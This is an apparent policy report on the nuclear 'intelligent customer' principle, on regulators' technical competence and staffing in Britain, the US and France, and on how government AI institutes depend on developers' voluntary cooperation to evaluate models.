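# Technical competence in safety regulators: the nuclear "intelligent customer" principle and government AI institutes

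## What an intelligent customer is, and why regulators need similar expertise

In nuclear safety, an intelligent customer is an organisation that buys safety work from outside but knows enough to specify, question and reject it. Suppose a company that runs a nuclear plant wants to change part of the cooling system and pays an engineering firm to write the safety case, which is the documented argument and evidence that the plant will be safe enough for its stated use. The firm's analysts assume that a standby pump starts within thirty seconds of a power failure, and much of the later calculation depends on that number. If nobody at the operating company can tell whether thirty seconds is right for this pump, the company is not acting as an intelligent customer.

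The pump is hypothetical, but Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also uses a safety case from an outside firm as an example in *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), its guide for inspectors judging how companies use contractors. ONR expects the company to make sure that the firm has suitably qualified people, follows an appropriate method and uses the correct data and assumptions. The company should also know the limits of the analysis and be able to challenge it. It does not need enough expertise to do the detailed analysis itself, but it needs a good deal more than a contract manager would have. Someone at the operating company should know that such pumps sometimes start late, ask where the thirty seconds came from, and recognise a bad answer.

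### The parties and the definition

The operating company in this example is the licensee, which holds the nuclear site licence and has prime responsibility for safety on the site. The engineering firm is a contractor, an outside firm or person that supplies goods or services under a commercial contract. ONR, the regulator, attaches safety conditions to the licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and the licensee cannot hand over responsibility for meeting them to anyone who works for it. Contractors share legal accountability for the safety of their own operations on the site, but this does not reduce the licensee's responsibility.

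ONR wants expertise that is inside the licensee's organisation and answers to it, even if somebody else employs the experts. It does not count staff on formal secondment from the licensee's parent company as contractors. It also lets "embedded contractors", people from outside firms who train and work under the licensee's own arrangements, act as the intelligent customer.

ONR defines the intelligent customer by five abilities. The organisation can:

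1. see where and when it needs work;
2. specify what the work should be;
3. understand and set suitable standards for it;
4. supervise and control it;
5. review, evaluate and accept what others have done on its behalf.

ONR also quotes a shorter definition from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that writes nuclear safety standards. The IAEA defines an intelligent customer as an organisation or individual with the competence to "specify the scope and standard of a required product or service" and then assess whether what is delivered meets those requirements.

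The IAEA's shorter wording covers only the start and end of a purchase. A company could satisfy it and still fail to notice that it needed an analysis, or learn only on delivery that the work had gone wrong months earlier. A more serious gap is that the test compares the product with the buyer's own specification, which may be poor. If the operating company never asked for evidence on the pump's starting time, the contractor can meet every requirement in the contract and still deliver a safety case with a serious error. ONR's third ability, setting *suitable* standards, partly covers this. So does another IAEA text, the 2016 safety standard on leadership and management, in which the agency uses the term "informed customer" and asks the organisation to check what it receives against the applicable safety requirements.

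The definitions also differ on who can be an intelligent customer. The IAEA allows for an individual, while ONR treats the role as a function of the licensee as a whole, probably spread over several people. ONR's version seems safer, since a company that relies on one knowledgeable engineer loses its expertise if that engineer resigns.

The word "accept" implies that the buyer can also refuse, although neither definition contains the word "refuse". A buyer's acceptance is worth something only if the buyer could have said no and knew enough to see when it should.

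### Why the regulator is not a customer, and what it needs anyway

A licensee and its regulator both read the same safety case and can reject it, but only the licensee commissions the work and owns the risk. The regulator's inspectors assess what the licensee submits, using published Safety Assessment Principles, and ONR draws on their judgement when it decides whether to permit an activity. ONR defines an intelligent customer in terms of work that others do on the organisation's behalf. Nobody writes a safety case on ONR's behalf, so a regulator in this position cannot be an intelligent customer under that definition. This report therefore uses the term "regulator competence" for the knowledge, staff and means with which a regulator reaches its own judgement on what it is told.

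| What the task demands | Licensee, as buyer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Knows what the analysis means for its own plant | Knows whether the argument supports the proposed use |
| Question | Presses the contractor | Presses the licensee |
| Refuse | Rejects the contractor's work | Withholds permission |
| Specify | Writes the requirements for the work | Does not commission the work |
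| Supervise | Oversees the work in progress | Checks that the licensee oversees it |

Standards fit this division less neatly because both parties set them. The licensee sets them for a particular contract, and the regulator does so in the sense that it publishes the principles by which it will judge a safety case. A regulator that hires consultants to help with an assessment also becomes the buyer for that work, so all of the five abilities ONR lists then apply to it directly.

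One could argue that a regulator needs little technical knowledge of its own, because the licensee carries prime responsibility. The regulator might check only that the licensee is competent, meaning that it has a policy on contractors, named people in the key posts and records of what they did. This costs less and keeps responsibility where the law puts it. Much of ONR's advice to inspectors takes this form. They should ask the licensee to explain how it wrote the specification and assessed the tenders, why the chosen contractor suited the task, and how it evaluated the contractor's work.

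The licensee's answers are technical, so the inspector needs expertise to judge them. A licensee might reply that thirty seconds is a cautious figure because similar pumps started within twenty in tests. To do more than write that down, an inspector has to know enough about pumps to ask how similar those were, and whether they were cold when tested or had been running earlier that day. A licensee short of experts may also have taken its answers from the contractor, in which case the contractor is in effect defending its own work to the regulator. ONR expects the licensee to be able to lead the presentation of the safety case, which should make this harder to hide, but only if the regulator can tell whether the licensee understands the answers it gives.

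This argument supports giving regulators expertise similar to a licensee's, but it does not show that they need as much of it. A licensee has to know its own plant in detail. A regulator can often manage with less of that detail, and it sees how several licensees handle the same problem. Expertise also carries a risk, because inspectors who know enough to redesign a cooling system may be tempted to do so. A competent regulator has to judge the work without taking it over, because once it starts specifying the solution, the licensee can say with some justification that the design was not really its own.

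The case for regulator competence rests on the regulator's task, not on the definition of an intelligent customer, which ONR wrote for licensees. Evidence about one role applies only partly to the other. A licensee's failure because nobody could understand a contractor's analysis is relevant to regulators, who must understand such analyses too, while a failure to supervise a building site is much less relevant.

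### Where the term comes from

Jones's *The Intelligent Customer*, a Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission paper on licensing small reactors, credits ONR with coining the phrase and gives "smart buyer" as another name for it. Jones cites no source for ONR having coined it. ONR's statutory functions come from the Energy Act 2013, but the British argument about outsourcing nuclear expertise goes back to the 1990s, before ONR existed. ONR's own reference for the IAEA definition is a 2011 OECD booklet on how regulators should assess licensees' oversight of contractors. The phrase probably began with ONR's predecessors or the industry, though these dates don't establish who used it first.

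According to LexisNexis' *Intelligent Customer meaning*, a legal glossary entry, "intelligent customer" is a descriptive term from regulatory guidance that neither statute nor case law in Britain defines. Its practical force comes from the licence conditions that the guidance helps inspectors apply.

Several similar terms are easily confused with "intelligent customer". British government and civil engineering bodies use "intelligent client" for an organisation that runs whole projects and programmes well. ONR sees some overlap with its own term but does not treat the two as equivalent. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors' "informed client" differs more, because it can include delivery partners and suppliers, whose work a nuclear licensee has to be able to judge from outside. Jones adds the "intelligent contractor", a supplier that understands its customer's technical and quality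 requirements. A firm in the middle of a supply chain may have to be an intelligent contractor to the company above it and an intelligent customer of the company below.

Jones holds newcomers to the same standard. The paper's intended readers include universities, former employees of reactor vendors and private individuals with a design for a small reactor, some of whom may have little more than the idea. An organisation that lacks nuclear experience still has all of a licensee's responsibilities, whatever the size of the reactor.

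### The government AI institutes

The same question arises for three public bodies that work on artificial intelligence (AI). Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025, when its mandate widened to include threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to the OECD. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its parent standards agency, NIST (2025), announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it had a third name, built on President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).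 NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its present tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers, the companies that build the models, and unclassified evaluations of the models' capabilities. The list includes no power to compel developers. Unlike the British and American bodies, which depend on developers' consent, the EU AI Office works under a binding law, the EU's AI Act, which places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Office is part of the European Commission, and in 2024 it was setting itself up with a mandate to evaluate the most advanced models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*.

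This was still true in Britain at the end of 2026, despite pressure to change it. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, called for a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. It found that the AI Security Institute had built world-class technical capacity but relied on companies to cooperate, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Ministers announced further protections in October, but Nuala Polo, who leads the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on UK public policy, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". At the end of November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked, but did not require, the companies to be transparent and offered them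 the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

An AI developer is roughly comparable to a nuclear licensee because it knows the system best and decides whether to put it into use. An outside evaluation firm that the developer hires resembles a contractor, and the Associated Press points out that developers can limit such firms' access or do without their evaluations. The British and American institutes do part of a regulator's job. They have to understand what a developer tells them and can question it, but they cannot refuse permission to put a system into use.

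When the UK government set the institute up, it took the view that a body that cannot refuse approval needs no less expertise than one that can, even though its mistakes block nothing. Its reasons were that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard of quality, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that touch on national security also require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. And a government that does not understand the technology will not regulate it effectively, whichever body ends up with the powers. Another reason is that an adviser has only its judgement to offer. A developer can ignore a badly reasoned report, but it has to obey a regulator's badly reasoned refusal, at least until it wins an appeal.

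The need for developers' consent also limits what an institute's experts can achieve. ITPro reports that the AI Security Institute has again had access to major American models before their release under a voluntary arrangement. But a competent regulator needs the means to reach a judgement as well as the people to make it, and when access is voluntary, the developer has a large say in how much of a model the institute's experts can examine.

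## What nuclear guidance requires of a company that buys safety work

The company that wants to change its cooling system answers to ONR for the whole safety case, including the parts that its contractor wrote. ONR describes what such a company needs in NS-TAST-GD-049, its guide for inspectors, which it last revised in July 2024. The guide has seven principles:

1. The licensee keeps a core safety capability: enough knowledge, experience and staff within its own organisation to stay in control of safety.
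2. It remains accountable for all of its business and keeps control and oversight of it, including work done by contractors.
3. It has a company policy on when to do work itself and when to buy it, and this policy takes account of nuclear safety.
4. It keeps an intelligent customer capability for all contracted work that may affect nuclear safety.
5. It gives such work only to contractors with the competence, resources and management systems to do it.
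6. It makes sure that contractors' staff understand what their work means for safety, and coordinates with them.
7. It makes sure that the work reaches the required level of safety and quality in practice.

ONR words the second and seventh principles with "shall" and the rest with "should". The principles set out what ONR expects, and they don't by themselves show that companies that follow them have fewer accidents. ONR bases them on experience, saying that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to several events and near misses, including problems in building the reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot and the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

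### The legal duty and the European rules

The guide advises inspectors, while the legal duty comes from the licence, chiefly Licence Condition 36 on organisational capability, which is printed in full in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). The licensee must "provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources" to operate the site safely. It must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, classify each change by its safety significance, and document why it is safe. ONR can order the licensee to halt a reorganisation, and the licensee then needs ONR's consent to resume it. ONR could therefore stop a company from closing its pump engineering team and buying the service instead.

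The condition does not mention contractors or intelligent customers. What it requires depends almost entirely on the word "adequate", and ONR explains its interpretation of that word in its guides. ONR applies the condition to new companies as well as established ones. For example, ONR's *NNB GenCo Licence Condition 36* (2012) assesses the arrangements made by the company that was to build two reactors at Hinkley Point C.

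A licensee could also lose its experts so gradually that no single change looks important. *LC 36*, ONR's inspection guide for the condition, calls this "salami slicing", and inspectors look for arrangements that guard against it. If the company transfers its pump engineers to a contractor one at a time, each transfer may look minor, but after the last one the company has nobody left who can question the contractor.

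European regulators make similar demands. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), which compares national practice and sets common reference levels, expects a licensee always to have enough competent staff "in house" to understand the safety case and the plant's actual design and operation. It also expects in-house staff who can specify, set standards for, manage and evaluate contractors' safety work. This second demand covers four of the five abilities in ONR's definition of an intelligent customer. The fifth is the ability to see where and when the company needs work, which staff who meet WENRA's first demand should also have.

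"In house" sounds stricter than ONR's own position, that the expertise should be within the licensee's organisation but not necessarily on its payroll. ONR considers its guidance consistent with both WENRA demands, which it quotes in *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), another guide for inspectors. The guidance is consistent with them only if a contractor who works inside the company for years counts as in-house staff.

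### How the parts fit together

The nuclear baseline is the licensee's record of every post and role that could directly or indirectly affect nuclear safety, from directors to control-room staff and maintenance workers. It lists the number of people and the competence that each needs. ONR regards it as a safety case for people. When the licensee wants to reorganise, it compares the proposal with the baseline to see what it would lose.

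The core safety capability is the part of the baseline made up of the technical, operational and managerial staff who together understand the safety case and keep the site running in accordance with it. It includes the engineer who knows why the standby pump has to start within thirty seconds, but probably not the fitter who services the pump, who is still on the baseline.

The core includes the intelligent customer roles and the design authority, the function that understands the plant's design as a whole and maintains its integrity over the plant's life. Under ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), the design authority is independent of the people who operate the plant and reports to the board. It can approve or reject design changes, so it can turn down a new cooling system even if operations staff want it running by a certain date. It can also recommend that operations stop, but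 cannot order it.

The intelligent customer and design authority roles overlap but are distinct. A licensee buys many things besides design work, such as training, computer systems and decommissioning, and needs people across the company who can judge them. When the design authority relies on an outside designer, it becomes the intelligent customer for that designer's work.

ONR also describes the board as the "ultimate" intelligent customer and would like its members to be trained for this. Few directors are likely to query a pump's starting time themselves, but they could reasonably ask who had queried it and what the answer was.

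### Who may hold the expertise

ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure source of core safety capability, but it also accepts staff on secondment from the licensee's parent company and embedded contractors. The licensee needs formal arrangements to stop seconded staff from going back, individually or as a group, before it has secured continuity. Embedded contractors go through the licensee's own competence checks and need no more supervision than an employee would.

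The licensee has to justify the balance between its employees and other workers, and the baseline has to show which posts contractors hold. ONR does not require the licensee to follow the procedure for organisational change when it replaces one competent employee with another, but does require it when a contractor replaces an employee.

A contractor who writes safety cases may or may not belong on the licensee's baseline, depending on the role. The nuclear industry's good-practice guide, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), separates contractors who fill a continuing role from those who carry out a specific task. A contractor who spends years supporting the safety case for a new facility may fill a continuing role and so belong on the baseline. One who helps with an unusually heavy workload is carrying out a specific task and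 stays off it, but the licensee still needs an intelligent customer for the work. The engineering firm in the pump example is also carrying out a specific task, so somebody on the licensee's baseline has to be able to judge what it delivers.

ONR does not let a licensee count the "responsible designer" towards its core safety capability. The responsible designer is an outside organisation, often the firm that designed the plant, with a formal duty to maintain detailed knowledge of particular systems. ONR accepts that before construction the designer may know far more about the plant than the future licensee does. It still regards the designer as an external resource, and it expects the licensee to take over more of the knowledge as the project moves through construction and commissioning into operation. Without this rule, a company could meet the standard by appointing the firm whose work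 it most needs to question.

An embedded contractor is in a more awkward position if her employer also sells safety cases to the licensee, because she may have to review her employer's analysis. ONR tells licensees not to give one person conflicting responsibilities, such as both carrying out an activity and overseeing it. Her position is not quite the same, but it seems close enough that a careful licensee would give the review to someone else.

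### Posts that depend on one person

A licensee can fill every post on its baseline and still be about to lose expertise it cannot replace. ONR therefore expects a vulnerability assessment, in which the licensee looks for "singletons" (posts or skills that depend on one person), people with too many or conflicting roles, posts held by contractors, and approaching retirements. Dependence on a contractor is more serious if the service is scarce and in demand, the task needs detailed knowledge of the site, or few qualified replacements exist.

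Suppose only one engineer at the operating company understands the standby pumps, and she plans to retire in two years. The assessment should list her post as a singleton. The company would then need a successor in training and a contingency plan in case she leaves early. If she is away for more than four weeks, ONR expects a formal assessment of the risk. ONR also wants the design authority to prepare in case a responsible designer, a firm the company hires, becomes insolvent or is taken over by another firm.

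The Safety Directors Forum gives a hypothetical example of a company with eight kinds of post. Each has at least as many people as the baseline requires, so counting vacancies would reveal no problem. Yet three need action and have no plan. In two of these, somebody is about to retire, and in the third, the only engineer has no immediate successor. The company also has only one safety case author, but it has identified a successor and is training them.

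The obvious remedy is to train or recruit a second person. For scarce skills, the Forum suggests having more qualified people than the workload needs. Some companies are working together to develop specialists in criticality, the field concerned with preventing accidental chain reactions. Some licensees record interviews with experienced staff before they leave, although a short notice period may not leave enough time. The Forum also gives examples of weaknesses that a local manager cannot fix, including restrictive pay, recruitment bans and national skills shortages.

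### The contractor's safety case, step by step

The licensee first has to recognise that it needs the work. For example, someone has to realise that changing the cooling system affects an existing claim about how quickly water starts to flow after a power failure, so the safety case needs revision. The company then decides whether to do the analysis itself. Under the third principle, it may consider cost but should not let cost override safety, and it should ask whether buying the work would weaken its core capability.

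The company then writes the specification. In this case, it should ask for evidence of how long the pump takes to start under actual operating conditions, including a cold start.

The licensee has to judge the technical quality of tenders as well as their price. ONR expects a contractor's staff to be as well qualified as the licensee's own staff would have to be for the same role, even if they work far from the site. This requirement extends to subcontractors, so if the engineering firm passes the pump calculation to a smaller firm, the licensee needs assurance about that firm too. This is one reason ONR advises against unnecessarily long supply chains.

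The sixth principle therefore matters even for desk work. An analyst who knows how much depends on the thirty-second figure is more likely to check it than to copy it from an old report as just another input.

During the work, the licensee matches its supervision to the risk and the contractor's record. Suppose the analysts discover halfway through that nobody has tested this model of pump from cold, and they propose using results from a similar one, which may look like a small change to the contract. ONR wants both sides to have people who can assess what such changes mean for safety. The licensee's engineer has to decide whether the other pump is similar enough. If she moves to another job before deciding, a formal handover should ensure that her successor knows the question is still open.

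When the work is finished, the intelligent customer confirms that it meets the specification and formally accepts it, with help from other experts if necessary. The design authority decides whether the design change can go ahead. The licensee then takes the lead in presenting the argument to ONR, though the contractor's analysts can presumably help with details.

ONR lets the licensee adjust its oversight according to how important the work is for nuclear safety. A safety case for emergency cooling would justify a good deal of oversight, because an error in it could have severe consequences.

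### How much the licensee has to know

Under ONR's guidance, the licensee has to be able to challenge an analysis but need not be able to carry it out. In the pump example, the contractor might use a computer model to calculate how hot the reactor fuel becomes before cooling water arrives. The licensee's engineer should know that the answer depends on how long the pump takes to start, and she might ask what happens if it takes forty-five seconds. She should also find out whether anyone has checked the model against experiments in similar conditions, and which failures the analysts left out. She can ask all of this and understand the replies without being able to run the model or reproduce the calculation.

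The limit makes practical sense because a licensee may need a particular analysis only once in several years. To be able to do every such analysis itself, it would have to duplicate the staff of every specialist firm it uses. Those specialists would have little to do between projects and would probably lose some of their skill.

The main difficulty is finding people with this intermediate level of knowledge. Engineers probably learn the weak points of an analysis largely by doing such analyses early in their careers. A company that buys all its analyses gives its younger staff no chance to learn this way. It can recruit from its contractors for a time, but it then depends on them to train its reviewers. ONR tells licensees to consider whether their core capability might degrade over time, particularly if they plan to contract out major parts of their technical work. A licensee that keeps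 some analysis in house for practice seems more likely to maintain that capability than one that keeps only reviewers.

ONR expects more of the design authority. An appendix on the minimum knowledge it should have includes detailed knowledge of the calculations that show the design is adequate, and the ability to reproduce them if needed. According to a footnote, the licensee will normally have this ability through a close contract with the responsible designer, whose work it oversees, so the requirement is largely consistent with the limit on depth. The licensee therefore has to know why the calculations are right and have access to someone who can repeat them.

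Repeating the calculation is a weak solution if the same firm did the original. That firm may well assume the same thirty seconds and reach the same wrong answer, so the repeat would reveal an arithmetic error but probably not a bad assumption. To find a bad assumption, the licensee needs either a second firm or an engineer of its own who doubts the number.

### What an inspector can and cannot check

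Under ONR's inspection guide for Licence Condition 36, the inspection covers four groups: the board and executives, the person responsible for the arrangements, managers, and the workforce. Inspectors look at vulnerability assessments and sample recent organisational changes. They may also consult the licensee's internal regulator, its own independent safety function. ONR wants them to check that posts are filled and that the people in them can realistically do the work to the required standard.

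For the pump safety case, the records would answer some questions much better than others.

| Question | What the inspector can examine | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does somebody have the job of reviewing it? | The baseline and her formal appointment | Whether she had time to read the calculation |
| Is she competent? | Her qualifications, experience and training | Whether she would notice a wrong but plausible number |
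| Can she reject it? | Her written authority and reporting line | Whether she would do so if it delayed the project |
| Did she review it? | Her comments, the replies and the signed acceptance | Whether she questioned the assumptions or only the presentation |

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. Figures on overtime and backlogs help show whether the reviewer had enough time. ONR relies on such indicators because analysing every task on the baseline in detail would not be feasible. An interview can also reveal more about her competence than a training record.

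Establishing whether anyone would actually object is much harder. ONR approaches this mostly by removing obstacles to an objection. The design authority's independence from operations and its line to the board both help. ONR also looks for a process to settle disagreements with the plant's operators, and for arrangements that stop outside designers from bypassing the design authority and dealing directly with the operators. A company could have all of these and still employ people who never object, perhaps because the last person who delayed a project was not promoted.

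Past behaviour is better evidence. ONR asks inspectors to look for unsafe or poor work by contractors and, if they find any, to consider whether the licensee had identified it and planned how to learn from it. This is probably the most informative check in the guide, because a licensee that missed such a problem cannot easily claim that its reviewers were effective. But inspectors can make this check only after an error has come to light. If the pump has never had to start in an emergency, nobody may know yet that the thirty-second figure was wrong.

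Counting rejections is less reliable. A licensee that has rejected no safety cases in three years may have excellent contractors, or its reviewers may approve whatever they receive. The Safety Directors Forum suggests monitoring the amount of rework and unsatisfactory deliverables, but a rise in these could mean either worse contractors or better reviewers. Reviewers who know that an inspector is counting their objections can also raise more of them, mostly trivial. The Forum warns that compliance arrangements added on to normal business encourage a culture of trying to appear compliant.

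An inspector could learn more by choosing one assumption in the safety case and asking the licensee's engineer, without the contractor in the room, why she accepted it. If she can explain what evidence she asked for and what would have changed her mind, she probably challenged the work. This takes longer than checking a training record, and the inspector has to know enough to choose an assumption that matters.

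The inspector needs similar knowledge to judge whether the licensee has enough experts. ONR sets no minimum number of engineers and no maximum share of contractors. The licensee proposes the size of its core safety capability and explains why. Inspectors consider those reasons and check that the licensee maintains the level it specified. That flexibility is sensible, since a working reactor and a site that is closing down need different staff. But if the licensee specifies two pump engineers and employs two, its records will be in order even if the plant needs four.

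## How nuclear regulators define, staff and check their own competence

A nuclear regulator needs to hire, train and keep inspectors who can judge which assumptions in a safety case to question. The IAEA requires this of regulators in *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (GSR Part 1), revised in 2016. A regulator must have a plan that states how many staff it needs and what they have to know. It must also have a process for maintaining their competence, with training based on an analysis of the skills its work demands.

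GSR Part 1 allows regulators to take outside advice, but the advice does not relieve them of their responsibilities. A regulator must keep enough core competence to make informed decisions, and must be able to assess both the advice and licensees' submissions. This is the closest international equivalent of the intelligent customer principle for regulators. Unlike ONR's version for licensees, it covers free advice from a committee as well as work done under contract.

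The IAEA cannot penalise a country whose regulator has too few engineers. The Convention on Nuclear Safety does require its members to give their regulators adequate competence and resources, but, as with the British licence condition, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as "adequate".

The IAEA's 2013 guide *Managing Regulatory Body Competence* gives more detailed advice, drawing on expert opinion and a questionnaire answered by 20 regulators. It uses the term "intelligent customer" for a regulator that buys outside support, and lists eight things such a regulator should be able to do. Most of them, such as specifying and supervising the work, resemble ONR's five abilities, but interpreting the results "in the context of regulatory control" does not. For example, a consultant might test a standby pump 100 times and report that it started within 30 seconds in 97 of the tests. The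 regulator would still have to decide whether three late starts are acceptable.

### The four groups of competences

The IAEA defines competence as a combination of knowledge, skills and attitudes, and sorts what a regulator needs into four groups:

1. **Law and organisation:** the legal framework, the regulations, and the regulator's own policies and management system.
2. **Technical disciplines:** basic science, its application to nuclear plants, and specialised fields such as accident analysis or the reliability of control software.
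3. **Regulatory practice:** reviewing safety cases, authorising activities, inspecting, enforcing and writing regulations.
4. **Personal and behavioural competences:** analytical thinking, communication, teamwork, leadership and safety culture, among others.

Technical knowledge is only one of the four groups of competence, and not every task calls for it. In the IAEA's sample tables, reviewers and inspectors need all three levels of technical knowledge, from basic science to specialised fields, while staff who grant or withdraw authorisations need no specific technical competence beyond a general baseline. The official with the power to refuse may therefore rely on colleagues to explain why a refusal is justified. This division of labour is sensible in a large organisation, but a technical objection can be lost or softened before it reaches that official.

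The fourth group includes a questioning attitude, which is similar to the willingness to object that inspectors find hard to verify in a licensee. The IAEA accepts that attitudes cannot be fully taught and depend partly on the organisation's culture.

### A gap analysis for one reviewer

The IAEA's *Methodology for the Systematic Assessment of the Regulatory Competence Needs (SARCoN)* (2015) sets out a procedure for applying the four groups. Managers list the tasks of a post and rate the competence each task requires. "Basic" means general competence, "medium" is enough for routine cases, and "high" is for more sophisticated cases or strategic work. For each area of competence, the post requires the highest level any of its tasks demands. The person in the post then rates herself without seeing the required levels, so that those levels do not influence her answers. The IAEA recommends that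 her manager rate her too, and that they discuss any differences.

Suppose a regulator has just hired an engineer to review reactor control software. She used to write such software for a reactor supplier. In her new job, she must judge whether the software will reliably start the standby pumps, ask the licensee for missing evidence, and supervise an outside laboratory that tests the code. The ratings below are invented, with 1 for basic, 2 for medium and 3 for high.

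| Area of competence | Judge reliability | Ask for evidence | Supervise laboratory | Required | Her level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software reliability | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Regulations and guides | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Review and assessment | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Communication | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Her largest gap is in review and assessment. She knows how to write reliable software, but has little practice in judging other people's arguments that their software is reliable. Her extra skill in communication does not offset this, because surpluses don't count in this method. Working beside an experienced reviewer would probably help more than a course. The IAEA also advises regulators not to put recruits from the industry straight into roles that might compromise independence, so she should not begin by reviewing her former employer's code. A new graduate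 in the same post would also have a gap in software reliability, which might take years to close.

If nobody on the staff has the required level of competence, the regulator can train someone, move someone from another unit, recruit, or buy the expertise. When a regulator buys expertise, the IAEA considers it important to have at least one senior expert in the subject on the regulator's own staff to act as a "knowledgeable customer". One expert is very few, because the regulator would then depend on a single person.

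The ratings themselves have a more basic weakness. An engineer who has never heard of a type of software failure cannot know that she should mark herself down for it. Her manager's rating is supposed to correct such mistakes, but the IAEA observes that staff who carry out the work usually need the deepest technical knowledge, while managers need an overall understanding. The manager's check is therefore likely to be least reliable for the most specialised posts. An outside specialist could check the ratings better, at least for a few important posts.

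The ratings also don't show whether the regulator has enough people, but the IAEA asks managers to separate a lack of competence from a lack of staff. It regards a review every three years as good practice, or sooner if the regulator reorganises or takes on new functions. Three years may be reasonable for reactors, whose designs change slowly, but it would be far too long for an AI institute.

### Where regulators keep their experts

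The IAEA leaves each country to decide how much expertise its regulator should employ and how much it should obtain elsewhere. The United States, Britain and France have made different choices.

| | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the experts work | Mostly in the regulator | In the regulator, with contracts for extra analysis | In a separate institute until 2025, now in the regulator |
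| Approximate staff | 2,885 in January 2025 | 700 | 2,000 after the merger |
| Main source of money | Fees from licensees and applicants | Charges to the industry | State budget, with levies on operators |
| Pay | The agency's own scale, under federal limits | ONR's own scale, under government pay controls | A mixture of civil service and private-law terms |

These staff numbers are not a ranking, because the regulators oversee different numbers of reactors and have different duties outside nuclear power, and the French total includes many researchers.

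The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employs most of its specialists directly and has its own research office, though it also buys work from the national laboratories. Its reviewers see applications from many companies and can build experience over a career. An inspector typically needs about two years to qualify, so the NRC cannot quickly replace one who leaves. The agency belongs to the "excepted service", which frees it from some of the usual federal hiring rules.

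ONR also relies on its own specialists, but its staff is much smaller, so it more often has to buy analysis in unusual fields. Buying makes sense when a regulator needs a specialism only occasionally. In a small country, however, the consultants who know most about a reactor may already work for its operator or designer. The IAEA accepts the use of consultants only if they are effectively independent of the operator and its contractors, which could rule out the best-qualified firms.

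France went furthest in separating the experts from the regulator. Until the end of 2024, ASN, a nuclear safety authority of roughly 500 people, made the decisions, while most of the analysis came from IRSN, a public institute of roughly 1,700 people that also carried out research. IRSN was a technical support organisation, an expert body outside the regulator that gives it analysis and advice. It could offer scientists a career in research, and because it published its opinions, outsiders could see when ASN had departed from them. ASN still needed staff who could ask IRSN the right questions and understand the answers, because a regulator remains responsible for its decisions whether its advice comes from an expert institute or a consultant.

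A law of May 2024 merged the two bodies, and the combined authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025. The government argued that a single body would decide faster as France prepared to build new reactors, make better use of scarce specialists, and communicate more consistently in an emergency. Opponents, including many of IRSN's own staff, feared that experts would come under pressure to reach the conclusions their managers wanted, and that some would leave during the merger. To address the first concern, the law requires ASNR to distinguish the people who carry out expert assessments from those who prepare decisions.

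The merger brings experts closer to decision-makers, who can now question an analyst directly when they doubt a calculation. But if both report to the same managers, the public has less reason to treat the analysis as a second opinion. How much less depends largely on whether ASNR continues to publish expert opinions that its own decisions do not follow. The merger is too recent to judge from its safety record whether its supporters or critics are right.

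All three countries make the nuclear industry pay for at least part of its regulation. US law requires the NRC to recover almost all of its budget through fees, apart from certain excluded activities, and ONR recovers nearly all of its costs from the industry. Fees can rise with the number of applications, which makes it easier to pay for more reviewers, but they also give companies a reason to complain that a regulator employs too many people. Fees do not make the NRC financially independent, because Congress still decides how much it may spend. The NRC requested $892.3 million for fiscal 2027, about 8% less than in 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026).

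### The NRC's losses since 2025

The NRC's staff grew from 2,686 in January 2022 to 2,885 on 19 January 2025, the day before President Trump's second term began, according to the NRC's *August Senate EPW Request*, a set of answers to senators. Slides from the NRC's *Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Briefing* (2026) show that the staff then began to shrink.

| Departures from the NRC | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 4 April |
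|---|---|---|---|
| Retirements | 117 | 195 | 144 |
| Resignations | 57 | 160 | 31 |
| All departures | 249 | 387 | 182 |

Resignations nearly tripled in 2025. Most departures in early 2026 were retirements, but federal employees often retire around the turn of the year, so three months of figures may overstate the annual rate.

In May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The slides give 569 departures for roughly the same period. The difference is exactly 59, so Crowell's 510 may already have been a net figure, though this could be a coincidence. Either way, the NRC would have had about 2,400 staff left, about a sixth fewer than in January 2025. Its 2027 budget request includes a staffing figure of 2,606. Budgets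 and headcounts measure staff differently, but the agency would apparently have to recruit many people just to fill the posts it was asking Congress to fund.

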